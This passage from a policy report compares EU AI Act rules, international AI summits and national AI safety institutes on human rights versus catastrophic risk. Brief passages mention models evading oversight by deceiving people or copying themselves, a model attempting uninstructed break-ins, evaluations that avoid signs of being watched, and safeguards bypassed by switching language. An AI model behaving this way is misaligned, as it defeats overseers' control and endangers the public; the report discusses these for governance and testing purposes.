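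Membership is the hardest problem, because a protocol would bind only the states that joined it. The United States is unlikely to ratify even the parent treaty for now. China took no part in the negotiations and could join only after the treaty enters into force, if the Committee of Ministers invites it and the existing parties consent unanimously.

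## The EU AI Act, where rights and catastrophic risk share one law

The European Union's AI Act has much of what the Council of Europe's treaty lacks. It binds private companies directly, sets a threshold for the most capable models and lets a regulator fine their developers. It also puts protections against discrimination and duties to prevent mass harm in one statute, and some of the same officials enforce both. This makes the Act a good place to look for evidence of whether either kind of rule crowds out the other.

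The Act is only partly a rights-based instrument. CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* classes it as product safety law, which relies on technical standards to turn broad requirements into something a company can check. The European Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by how dangerous their uses were. The Parliament and the Council of member state governments later added a chapter on general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The law entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties were due to start in stages.

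### Duties on uses and duties on models

Most of the Act's duties depend on what people use a system for. The Act bans some practices and imposes heavier duties on "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or because Annex III lists its use. The annex includes uses in policing, migration, education, recruitment and access to welfare. The provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that developed it, must manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, examine training data for bias, keep technical records and make human oversight possible.

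Article 27 also requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. Before first use, the deployer must describe how and how often it will use the system, whom the system is likely to affect, how it could harm them and how staff will supervise it. It must also plan what to do if harm occurs, including how people can complain. It then sends the results to the national market surveillance authority, the regulator that checks products on sale.

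The duty in Article 27 is narrower than its name suggests. It applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. An ordinary employer that screens job applicants with AI does not have to do an assessment. The duty also excludes AI that helps run critical infrastructure such as power and water supplies, although a failure there could hurt far more people than a biased credit score.

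The chapter on general-purpose models regulates them by capability instead of use. Every provider has duties on documentation and copyright. Article 55 adds four more for models with systemic risk, which the Act defines as a large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models. The provider must test the model, including by attacking it as a hostile user would; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; and protect the model and its hardware against intruders. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic steps of arithmetic). The Commission can also designate models below that threshold.

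Much of the trouble has come from the definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65). The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of "negative effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights" or society as a whole. Finally, it must be able to spread at scale. The definition therefore covers harm to rights as well as to public safety, but a harm to rights counts only if it is specific to high-impact capabilities.

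### How discrimination left the compulsory list

Article 55 does not name the risks a provider must assess. The Act largely leaves that to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which providers can voluntarily follow to show they comply. The Commission appointed independent experts to chair the drafting, including Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who also chaired the International AI Safety Report. Nearly 1,000 participants contributed, according to *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Hill, 2025). The Code went through three drafts before the final text of July 2025, and the list of risks changed each time.

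| Text | Risks on the main list | Place of harms to rights |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, 14 November 2024 | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; automated AI research; manipulation; large-scale discrimination | Discrimination on the main list |
| Second draft, 19 December 2024 | Cyber offence; the same weapons; loss of human oversight; manipulation; large-scale illegal discrimination | Discrimination compulsory; privacy and abusive images "for consideration" |
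| Third draft, 11 March 2025 | Cyber offence; the same weapons; loss of control; manipulation | Discrimination and privacy optional |
| Final code, July 2025 | The same four | Providers must screen for them, then decide whether they are systemic |

The law firm DLA Piper's *EU AI Office publishes a first draft of the General-Purpose AI Code* lists the six original entries. At that stage, rights advocates were trying to widen the entry on discrimination. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, wanted the drafters to delete "large-scale" and "illegal" from it. CDT (2024) argued that companies might neglect discrimination against small minorities because it would not look large-scale, and that nobody was sure how discrimination law applied to these models.

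The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* kept both words and made automated AI research part of loss of oversight. It described discrimination as the product of a model's "propensities", or tendencies, and excluded deliberate misuse. This gave discrimination a compulsory place but tied it only loosely to the Act, which defines systemic risk by capabilities. In a note to the draft, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, warned that the list might belong in the Office's own guidelines, because systemic risk had to mean the same thing for companies that did not sign the code.

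The drafters removed discrimination from the compulsory list in March 2025. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) attributes this to a narrow reading of the definition, under which a risk must result directly from frontier capabilities. The drafters accepted that the optional risks were serious but considered them "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws". The four risks that remained had all been on the main list from the start, so the drafters did not drop discrimination to make room for a catastrophic risk.

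The four also include rights concerns. The second draft defined manipulation partly by its danger to fundamental rights and democratic values, and gave large-scale election interference as an example.

### What each wording requires of a provider

Under the second draft, a provider had to treat large-scale illegal discrimination as a systemic risk even if it disagreed. It had to define tiers of risk, identify a tier it would consider unacceptable, and explain which safeguards would keep the risk acceptable. For privacy violations and sexual images made without consent, the provider only had to consider whether they were systemic risks.

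Under the third draft, providers were to consider any reasonably foreseeable harm to rights, but to select it for full assessment only if it was specific to high-impact capabilities. Outside assessors would not have corrected an omission, because the draft required them to examine only the risks that the provider had identified.

The final code makes rights a fixed part of the opening search. The Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, hosts the text, and the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* sets out the procedure:

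1. The provider compiles a list of possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The examples it must draw on include non-discrimination, privacy, freedom of expression and child sexual abuse material.
2. It examines the nature and sources of those risks and decides which are systemic. A systemic risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, affect the EU market significantly and be able to spread at scale.
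3. It adds the four specified risks, whatever the result of the search.
4. For every risk now on the list, it writes scenarios, tests the model, estimates the probability and severity of harm, and decides whether the risk is acceptable.

A privacy risk that passes the second step is treated almost the same as a biological weapons risk. For the four specified risks, the provider must set measurable tiers based on what the model can do, but for other risks it may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable. In both cases, it commits to proceed with development, release or use only if it judges the risks acceptable. The provider sets these criteria itself, although it must justify them to the AI Office, so even the compulsory list does not define an acceptable level of risk.

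A company can stop assessing discrimination more easily than it can stop assessing chemical weapons risk. Suppose a developer finds that its new model rates speakers of a minority dialect as less employable. It must put discrimination on the opening list, but if it then finds the same bias in older, weaker models, it could conclude that the bias is not specific to frontier capabilities and do no further assessment under the code. If the model could also give real help with a chemical weapon, the developer would have to continue to the fourth step, even if it believed that weaker models offered the same help.

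If signatories learn after release that their model was involved in a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights, they must report it as a serious incident within 15 days. The code also lists discriminatory bias and disregard for fundamental rights among the possible sources of systemic risk. A provider investigating loss of control might therefore study the same tendencies that concern an equality lawyer, though for a different reason.

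### The arguments over a short list

CDT's case begins with the text of the AI Act. A recital in the Act's explanatory preamble mentions harmful bias, discrimination and loss of privacy among the risks that international work on these models has identified. The Act also treats risk as increasing with both a model's capabilities and its reach. A model that thousands of companies build on can spread an existing prejudice further than any earlier product could. In CDT's view, the drafters had added a condition that would let the most widely used models avoid scrutiny for their most ordinary harms.

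The drafters can reasonably defend their position from the text of the law. Courts can use recitals to interpret a definition but not to remove words from it, and the words "specific to" must exclude something. A bias found equally in small and large models is hard to call specific to frontier models. CDT has a better reply in research on dialect, which found that larger models could be more prejudiced against African-American English even though they understood it better. If that pattern holds for frontier models, at least some discrimination grows with capability, and the narrow reading does not justify leaving all discrimination off the list.

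CDT's most persuasive argument is that other laws don't fill the gap. The AI Act's high-risk duties apply to systems, and a product built on a frontier model may not be high-risk. Even if it is, its provider must address only the risks it can reasonably reduce through design or by giving users adequate technical information. Redesigning a recruitment tool may do little about bias from the underlying model. The EU's Digital Services Act requires only platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess risks to rights. The Digital Markets Act applies to designated "gatekeeper" companies and does not require them to assess such risks. Data protection law applies to some models, but regulators decide case by case which ones contain personal data.

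The *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants* (2025) also criticized the third draft, arguing that it was a poor model for future standards because it mentioned fundamental rights only for information and did not show companies where to start investigating. The letter added that the draft departed from the International AI Safety Report, which includes risks to rights among the risks of general-purpose models. This complaint has some force because Bengio led work on both documents. But the code can't cover every risk that researchers take seriously, as a scientific report can, because it has to stay within a legal definition.

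The chairs and vice-chairs of the safety chapter, who included safety researchers, said in a statement published with the final code that they had assumed the systemic risk duties would apply to only 5 to 15 companies, because the definition centred on risks specific to the most advanced capabilities. They feared that the threshold of 10^25 operations would soon cover hundreds of models, and asked the Commission to concentrate enforcement on risks specific to the frontier. Their main concern was to keep a demanding set of duties focused on a few companies, which a broad reading of systemic risk would have made harder. They did not present rights as unimportant.

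Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral AI and Anthropic had committed to signing the code by 30 July 2025, and Meta refused, according to the project page *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)*. Meta complained that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. These decisions were about the code as a whole, so they do not show what each company thought of the risk list. A shorter compulsory list was cheaper for all of them, which gave them a motive to lobby for it but does not prove that lobbying produced the change.

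### What the Digital Omnibus postponed

In November 2025, before most of the Act applied, the European Commission proposed amending it through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), part of a wider effort to simplify EU rules for business. The Parliament approved an amended version on 16 June 2026 and the Council on 29 June. The resulting law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect on 27 July, six days before the high-risk duties were due to start.

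The amendments moved those duties and left the duties for models with systemic risk in Articles 51 to 55 where they were.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models, including those with systemic risk |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, including duties to tell people about AI-generated content; enforcement against new general-purpose models |
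| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI systems that make sexual images of people without consent or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 August 2027 | Enforcement against general-purpose models already on the market in August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III uses, including the fundamental rights impact assessment (previously 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products (previously 2 August 2027) |

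Since August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand information from a company with a new frontier model and fine it for breaches. A city that uses AI to decide welfare claims need not assess the effect on claimants' rights until December 2027 at the earliest. If the supplier put the system on the market before that date and does not significantly change its design, the high-risk duties generally do not apply, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Legislators clarified that if one copy was lawfully sold before the deadline, later copies of the same type and model are treated the same way.

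The amendments simplified impact assessments as well as delaying them. A deployer can now reuse parts of the data protection assessment that privacy law already requires, and the AI Office must write a questionnaire to simplify the rest. National bodies that protect rights must now ask the market surveillance authority for documents created under the Act, instead of requesting them directly from companies as the original text allowed. The authority must answer without undue delay, and rights bodies keep any direct powers they have under other laws, so how much access they lose will depend on how quickly the authorities respond.

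Legislators also strengthened some protections by banning systems designed to produce abusive images, and systems that foreseeably produce them and lack adequate safeguards. The second draft of the code had listed such images among its "additional risks", and the final code still includes them in its opening search for risks. The amendments dealt with them by banning systems, which is roughly what the code's drafters had meant by leaving some harms to other parts of the Act.

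Protection against discrimination fared worse. The drafters had partly justified removing discrimination from the compulsory list by pointing to the Act's rules on AI systems, but sixteen months later legislators postponed the most relevant of those rules by sixteen months. Data protection and equality law still apply in the meantime. But a provider can now decide that a frontier model's bias is not a systemic risk, and the companies and authorities that use the model for high-risk purposes do not yet have the duties that were meant to catch that bias.

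### Competitiveness, missing standards and the charge of crowding out

The timetable gives little support to the complaint that rights rules divert effort from preventing catastrophe, and if anything was sacrificed, it was on the rights side. The frontier duties began on schedule, the code was ready within weeks of their start, and the AI Office gained its enforcement powers as planned.

Late standards and regulators seem to explain the delay better than concern about extreme risks crowding out rights. The Parliament's researchers report that the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies in May 2023 to write technical standards for high-risk systems by April 2025. They missed that deadline and then an extended one in August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management. Many member states were also late in setting up their regulators. Frontier developers needed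 neither the standards nor 27 national authorities, because they had a code of practice and a single supervisor in Brussels. The high-risk rules would have lacked the same standards and regulators even if the Act had contained no chapter on general-purpose models.

Pressure to make Europe more competitive turned those shortages into an argument for delay. Supporters of the amendments spoke of simplification, lower burdens and protecting European business. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act overregulates and places excessive demands on high-risk systems, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that most of the changes are cosmetic and that Brussels mainly gave itself more time. Supporters thus did not get the lighter duties they wanted, but people affected by high-risk systems still have to wait for protection.

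The same pressure probably affected the frontier rules too, but less. The second draft of the code had numerical performance indicators, such as the share of identified risks for which a company had defined an unacceptable level. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) dropped them and said readers should not expect them to return. The second draft had also encouraged companies to publish their safety frameworks and model reports with sensitive parts removed. Under the final code, they publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. That change makes it harder for outsiders to check companies' tests, whether for bias or for dangerous biology.

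Competitiveness may have weighed more heavily on the high-risk rules because they affect many more organisations in the EU. The code's chairs expected at most 15 providers to owe the systemic risk duties, and most of the likely candidates were large American firms, so those duties burden few EU voters or businesses. The high-risk duties reach hospitals, banks, manufacturers and public agencies throughout the EU, and many of these have influence over their own governments, which makes the duties harder to keep.

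### Staff in Brussels and in member states

Money and expertise could still cause conflict. In their statement, the chairs urged the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people and the whole team implementing the Act to 200, endorsing a proposal by a group of AI experts. They praised the existing staff but described them as few and constantly working to urgent deadlines, with nobody assigned to follow developments at the frontier. They also wanted faster hiring and higher pay, because the Office competes for specialists with companies and Britain's AI Security Institute.

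A comparable total for the national bodies that protect fundamental rights would be hard to calculate. Each country names its own, and the lists can include data protection authorities, equality bodies and ombudsmen, most of whose employees work on matters unrelated to AI. These bodies also draw on national budgets and mostly hire lawyers and investigators, so hiring another biosecurity specialist in Brussels does not take a post away from an equality body in Lisbon or Warsaw. In 2026, however, legislators used the recitals to the amending regulation to call on the Commission to give the AI Office enough permanent staff with technical expertise, and made no similar request for national rights bodies.

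Crowding out is more likely inside the AI Office. The 2026 amendments widened the Office's exclusive authority over AI systems built on general-purpose models. It now generally supervises these systems when the same corporate group developed both the system and the model, with exceptions for some specialised sectors. It also supervises AI within very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities can ask it to act against a system under its supervision, and it must tell them within four months whether it will. Some of this work will concern discrimination, privacy and abusive images.

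An office busy with complaints about chatbots could have fewer people to examine a report on loss of control. Managers could also treat every frontier release as an emergency and put off complaints about bias. But having one office do both jobs also helps, because staff who already know a company's model can investigate a harmful product built on it more quickly. The call for adequate resources expressly leaves the EU's budget procedure unchanged, so it guarantees no new posts. The powers are only months old, so it is too early to tell whether the broader mandate has slowed work on frontier models. Case numbers, staff assignments and response times from the next two years would show whether it has. When the European AI Board, where member states coordinate, met on 17 September 2026, its agenda still included setting enforcement priorities, according to *Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof*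 (Brinsa, 2026).

### Rules for uses and rules for the technology

The Act's structure also bears on a broader disagreement about what governments should regulate. In *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the American law professors Yonathan Arbel, Matthew Tokson and Albert Lin argue that governments should regulate AI as a technology as well as its particular applications. A government can write sensible rules for AI in hiring, medicine and cars and still have no one responsible for dangers that come from the technology itself, such as a general-purpose system that escapes its developers' control.

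The argument fits the 2021 version of the AI Act well. A general-purpose model has no single intended use, so a law that regulates products by their intended use would cover it only after someone had put it into a product. The chapter on general-purpose models partly addresses the objection by attaching duties to the model, and the code extends risk management to the period before release.

In criticizing the code, CDT similarly objects that rules on uses leave out harm that originates in the model, though its examples are prejudice and lost privacy. A rights group and a scholar worried about extinction could therefore both want earlier testing, better information for companies that build on a model, and independent assessors who are allowed to question a developer's choice of risks. They would disagree about which harms testing must cover, and a longer list would leave testers less time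 for each.

Defenders of the Act's mixed design usually argue that the law passed only because it combined protecting rights with limiting catastrophic risks, and that a separate bill on extreme risks would have failed. The negotiations give this some support. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for the models that underlie other AI products and proposed that developers regulate themselves. The Parliament insisted on binding duties, and governments that wanted the rest of the law had a reason to compromise. The Parliament would have had less to bargain with if extreme risks had been covered in a separate bill.

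"Only" is still too strong, because nobody tested a separate bill. The Commission's original proposal suggests that the rules on high-risk uses could have passed without a chapter on frontier models, so the frontier rules seem to have depended on the broader law more than the reverse. The broader law helped them by providing a legislative vehicle, a system of penalties and a reason for reluctant governments to keep negotiating. It also exposed them to political pressure on the Act as a whole. When the Commission reopened the Act in 2025 to reduce burdens on business, Articles 51 to 55 were as open to amendment as the duties on welfare software, and they survived because neither the Parliament nor the Council chose to change them.

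## AI summits and safety institutes

The EU addressed human rights and extreme risks in one binding law. Governments have also discussed both at a series of international AI summits, and several have set up safety institutes to test frontier models. The summits' declarations are not binding, and the British and American institutes rely on developers' voluntary cooperation. But summit agendas and institute budgets affect which dangers governments study, so they are a good place to check whether one concern is crowding out the other.

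### The four declarations

Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They recognised "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models and were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They also listed human rights, fairness, privacy and bias among the issues that governments had to address, called all of them "critically important", and did not present protecting human rights as competing with preventing catastrophic harm.

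The Seoul summit of May 2024 produced three documents, which the Australian government republished with *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Leaders of ten countries and the EU described safety, innovation and inclusivity as "interrelated goals". The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU gave examples of severe risks. One was that a model could meaningfully help a terrorist group make or use chemical or biological weapons. Another was that a model could evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The ministers planned to identify thresholds at which such risks became severe, and hoped to have proposals before the next summit, in France.

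The Paris summit of February 2025 had a much wider agenda. Its statement (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025) lists six priorities: access to AI, trustworthy AI, innovation, work, sustainability and international coordination. It commends the earlier summits for their work on safety but does not mention the thresholds. The word "risks" appears once, in a promise to keep addressing AI's effects on the integrity of information.

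A year later in New Delhi, governments agreed a declaration organised around skills, access, trustworthiness, energy efficiency, science, shared resources and economic growth. The text from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) contains the word "voluntary" ten times. The governments acknowledged the importance of security in AI systems, but the words "safety", "risk" and "human rights" do not appear in the text.

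Counting a few terms, including their use in headings, makes the change visible.

| Text | "frontier" | "catastrophic" or "severe" | "human rights" | "inclusive" or "inclusivity" | "growth" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | 8 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| Seoul leaders, 2024 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Seoul ministers, 2024 | 13 | 8 | 2 | 7 | 0 |
| Paris, 2025 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| New Delhi, 2026 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

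The counts are a rough guide, since the Paris and New Delhi texts are shorter than Bletchley's and a government can repeat a phrase without acting on it. "Growth" is hardly more common in the 2026 text than in the 2023 one, although the 2026 text has a section on economic growth. Much of the New Delhi text also addresses inclusion in other terms, by discussing affordable access to AI for poorer countries, but the text doesn't address extreme risk or human rights in other terms.

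### Two refusals in Paris

Fifty-eight countries, the EU and the African Union Commission signed the Paris statement. Britain and the United States did not, for different reasons. According to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, the British government thought the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and avoided "harder questions" about national safety. The best guide to the American position is Vice President JD Vance's speech at the summit, in which he warned that heavy regulation could damage a young industry and said he had come to talk about opportunity more than safety.

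Britain therefore wanted the Paris statement to deal more seriously with security, while the United States wanted governments to restrain the industry less. Neither objection was that the statement gave human rights too much space. A year later, both governments endorsed the New Delhi declaration. Unlike the Paris statement, it has a section on secure AI, though with no binding measures.

### What pushed extreme risk off the agenda

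One explanation for the change is that rights and inclusion displaced safety. The best evidence is the abandoned thresholds, a specific plan against catastrophic risk backed by the EU and 27 countries, including the United States, Britain and France. The governments had set themselves a deadline, but when it came they agreed a statement that covered gender equality, linguistic diversity, jobs and energy use instead. The number of participants had also grown, and 90 countries, the EU and the UN's agricultural development fund had endorsed the New Delhi declaration by the time India's foreign ministry published its list. A group of that size will usually settle for weaker commitments than 28 governments would. Fortune (2026) reports that many people had hoped New Delhi would give middle powers more influence over AI, and governments with that aim had little reason to spend the week on dangerous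 capabilities.

This explanation fits inclusion better than it fits human rights. If rights had displaced safety, references to rights should have increased as references to safety fell. But the Paris statement mentions human rights the same number of times as the Bletchley Declaration, and none of the six priorities it lists is about them. Rights groups, including ARTICLE 19, which defends freedom of expression, complained that the Paris summit had sidelined human rights too. The New Delhi statement doesn't mention human rights.

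Competition and investment explain both losses. The hosts in Paris and New Delhi wanted to attract AI companies, and President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in France around the time of the Paris summit. Fortune described the New Delhi summit as "big on investment, thinner on binding commitments", and reported a $200 billion boost. Companies' promises also changed. In Seoul, leading developers signed safety commitments for their frontier models. Their New Delhi commitments were about data on how people use AI and its effects on jobs, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026).

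The change of government in Washington in January 2025 also matters, because the United States had signed at Bletchley and Seoul under President Biden but refused to sign in Paris under President Trump. Trimming the human rights passages by any plausible amount would not have persuaded the new administration to accept international thresholds for severe risk.

The declarations alone do not show why negotiators dropped the thresholds. Some of the work continued elsewhere. The EU's Code of Practice, for example, now requires signatories to define measurable tiers for several severe risks. Because a body with legal powers took up that task, its loss from the summits did less damage than the table suggests.

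### What a safety institute does

Britain announced its AI Safety Institute around the time of the Bletchley summit. It had three functions, according to Bird & Bird's *Global superpowers sign agreement on AI safety at Bletchley Park*: testing advanced systems, carrying out basic research on safety, and exchanging information with other governments, companies and researchers. Testing is what distinguishes an institute from an ordinary policy office. A typical evaluation proceeds as follows:

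1. A developer gives the institute access to a model, often before release and usually under a voluntary agreement.
2. Specialists choose a danger, such as help with a chemical weapon, and break it into tasks that they can score safely.
3. They run the model on these tasks many times, with suitable tools, and may also try to defeat its safeguards.
4. They compare the results with earlier models, with human experts, or with people working without AI. The last comparison measures "uplift", the additional help that the model provides.
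5. They report the results to the developer and to officials, and publish some of them.

By January 2026 the British institute had tested more than 30 frontier models. In the House of Lords debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *AI Systems* (2026), a minister said that companies were using the institute's findings to strengthen their safeguards, including those against cyberattacks. A government witness told a UK parliamentary committee that the institute, which is not a regulator, complements the regulators by studying models in more depth before deployment, and that it often speaks to Ofcom, the communications and online safety regulator.

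### Britain drops bias from the remit

The British institute's original remit included rights. Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who created it, said it would explore everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks. Its early testing work included a technique for analysing training data for bias.

On 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit ended, the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It would concentrate on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and serious crime. A new team would work with the Home Office on criminal misuse, including the use of AI to make images of child sexual abuse. According to Fortune (2025), the language of Peter Kyle,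 the technology secretary, closely matched recent calls for governments to be less risk-averse about AI.

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of AI, told The Independent that he was "deeply concerned" to see bias cut from the remit. He pointed to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and said it was unclear whether anyone else would deal with the problem. Andrew Dudfield of Full Fact, a fact-checking organisation, said the change downgraded ethical considerations.

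Kyle (2025) answered the question about responsibility in a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee. He said his own department would address bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports projects to reduce discrimination, and its work on AI assurance, in which the users and suppliers of AI systems check them. He also said that the government could not ignore risks "from the models themselves", so loss of control remained a concern after bias had been dropped.

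In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, dismantled Kyle's former department, which had promised to handle bias. Verdantix's *Andy Burnham Has Centralized AI Policy Within His Office* (2026) reports that a new AI Taskforce, which answers directly to the prime minister, took responsibility for the institute and its security testing. The department's other duties went to several parts of government.

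### The American centre and the international network

The American institute, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), changed more. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), complaining that officials had used national security to justify "censorship and regulations."

The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) keeps voluntary testing and directs it towards "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The centre must also compare American and foreign AI, look for hidden weaknesses in adversaries' systems, and oppose burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. The statement does not mention bias or explicitly refer to losing control of a model. Carvao (2025) interpreted the new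 name as a turn from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and competitiveness. The mandate supports that reading, although testing for biological and chemical weapons risk is still a central task.

Another conflict arose in 2026, over secrecy. On 2 June President Trump ordered the Treasury and two security agencies to develop classified tests of advanced models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency would decide when to share results with developers and researchers. Later that month Senator Ted Budd wrote to the White House about reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations of frontier models (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He supported the security agencies' involvement but asked the administration to let the centre keep publishing as far as possible, because outside researchers relied on its work.

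The Trump administration finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It later refused to give key documents about the framework to a non-profit group that had sued for them, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports.

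The centre remained active. By October it was using the initials CAISSI, and FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes a new public test of the risks that models pose in chemistry. In November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced that the centre was seeking public comments on a draft guide to measuring uplift.

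Funding limits the centre's work more than rights questions ever did. Congress allocated the centre $10 million for 2026. IFP, a Washington think tank, estimated that the tasks the government had given it would cost up to $84 million, including almost $25 million for developing evaluations and standards. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, agreed at a hearing in January that it could use more resources, according to FedScoop (2026). In Britain, the 2026 Budget provided another £500 million for programmes including frontier testing, cyber defence and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, but the announcement did not specify the institute's share.

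The leaders in Seoul had wanted the institutes to share information about models, conduct joint evaluations and make their methods compatible. The institutes' network first met in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025, its members also dropped "safety" from the name, calling it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Under the new name, which refers only to technical work, members don't have to take a view about which harms matter most.

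### What testing lost and gained

The clearest loss was access to models before release, which lets an institute look for bias while the developer can still retrain the model. A programme that funds fairness projects has no comparable access. The government told the UK parliamentary committee that organisations deploying AI "remain accountable for discriminatory outputs". But a council that buys a product built on a frontier model can do little about prejudice in the underlying model. Campaigners had raised the same problem in Brussels.

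Removing rights questions may also have weakened the tests for extreme harm. The ministers in Seoul wanted testing methods that accounted for cultural and linguistic diversity. A researcher studying how a model treats speakers of different languages may find that it refuses a dangerous request in English but answers it in Zulu. The result would reveal both unequal treatment and a way around the safeguards against weapons. An institute can still run such tests under a security remit, but it would have less reason to employ people who specialise in them.

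The gains from a narrower remit are harder to establish. It gives scientists a clearer focus and makes it easier to cooperate with defence and intelligence agencies. It may also have protected the American centre from an administration that associated work on bias with censorship. But Kyle said the British institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. If they were right, the decision freed few staff to work on catastrophic risk. Showing convincingly that rights work had been a burden would require figures for the staff or money freed by dropping it, and neither the British nor the American announcement contains any.

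The two governments kept some rights concerns. Protecting children from sexual abuse is a human rights obligation, and Britain assigned more staff to this work, which it classed as a crime issue. Ministers chose to exclude bias and free speech, which were the politically contested subjects.

### One model and two sets of questions

A safety institute and a rights assessor would approach Anthropic's Claude Mythos, released in 2026, differently. The British institute evaluated the model's ability to attack computer networks. According to PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful systems, Mythos was the first model to complete the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a company network. The institute considered the model's hacking abilities unprecedented.

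Suppose a city council also wants to use Mythos to sort applications for public housing. The council carries out the kind of rights impact assessment that HUDERIA sets out.

| | Rights impact assessment | Safety institute evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | What will the council use the model for? | What is the most harmful thing the model can do? |
| People | Which applicants could lose out, and what do they think of the plan? | How much skill would an attacker still need? |
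| Evidence | Past decisions, complaints and interviews | Repeated attempts at scored tasks |
| Severity | How many people could it harm, and could the council reverse a mistake? | How far does the model get, and how does that compare with earlier models? |
| Response | Change or abandon the use, and compensate anyone it harms | Strengthen safeguards, warn defenders or advise against release |

The council would almost certainly miss the cyber finding, even if the assessors followed their method perfectly. Its officers have no simulated network, housing applicants could not tell them that the model can carry out a long attack, and sorting applications would not reveal that ability.

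The institute's evaluation would not detect harm to the applicants. The model might give lower priority to people with foreign surnames or misread letters written in poor English, and a council officer might accept its rankings without checking them. None of this would affect the model's score on a network attack. A model that failed at the third step of the attack could treat applicants just as unfairly as one that completed all 32. The evaluation also would not establish whether a police force that used the same hacking ability against journalists was acting lawfully.

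Both methods could miss a third problem, which is that the model might try to break into a system without being instructed to. People who fear a loss of control worry about this behavior. The simulated attack measures only what the model can do when someone instructs it to attack. Testing for uninstructed attacks requires different experiments, in which the model has an opportunity to misbehave and no apparent sign that it is being watched.

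The questions that safety institutes and rights assessors ask are most useful together when an attack succeeds. In November 2026 a cyberattack forced services at Britain's work and pensions ministry offline, and Burnham said there was evidence that AI had assisted it. A safety institute can explain how much AI helps such attackers. A rights assessor would ask which claimants could not manage without a payment, how they could reach an official while the system was down, and who owed them compensation. A government with both sets of answers would know which defences to strengthen first.

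### The Manchester Compact

Burnham brought extreme risk back to the diplomatic agenda on 30 November 2026. The day before, the AI Security Institute (2026) had written to him about the growing use of AI to build AI. The institute was "highly uncertain" but believed that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). It added that no reliable evidence showed current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

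Britain holds the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact". The core principle, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), is that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". Burnham proposed four guardrails:

1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
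2. Developers are open about risks with governments and the public, and report incidents quickly.
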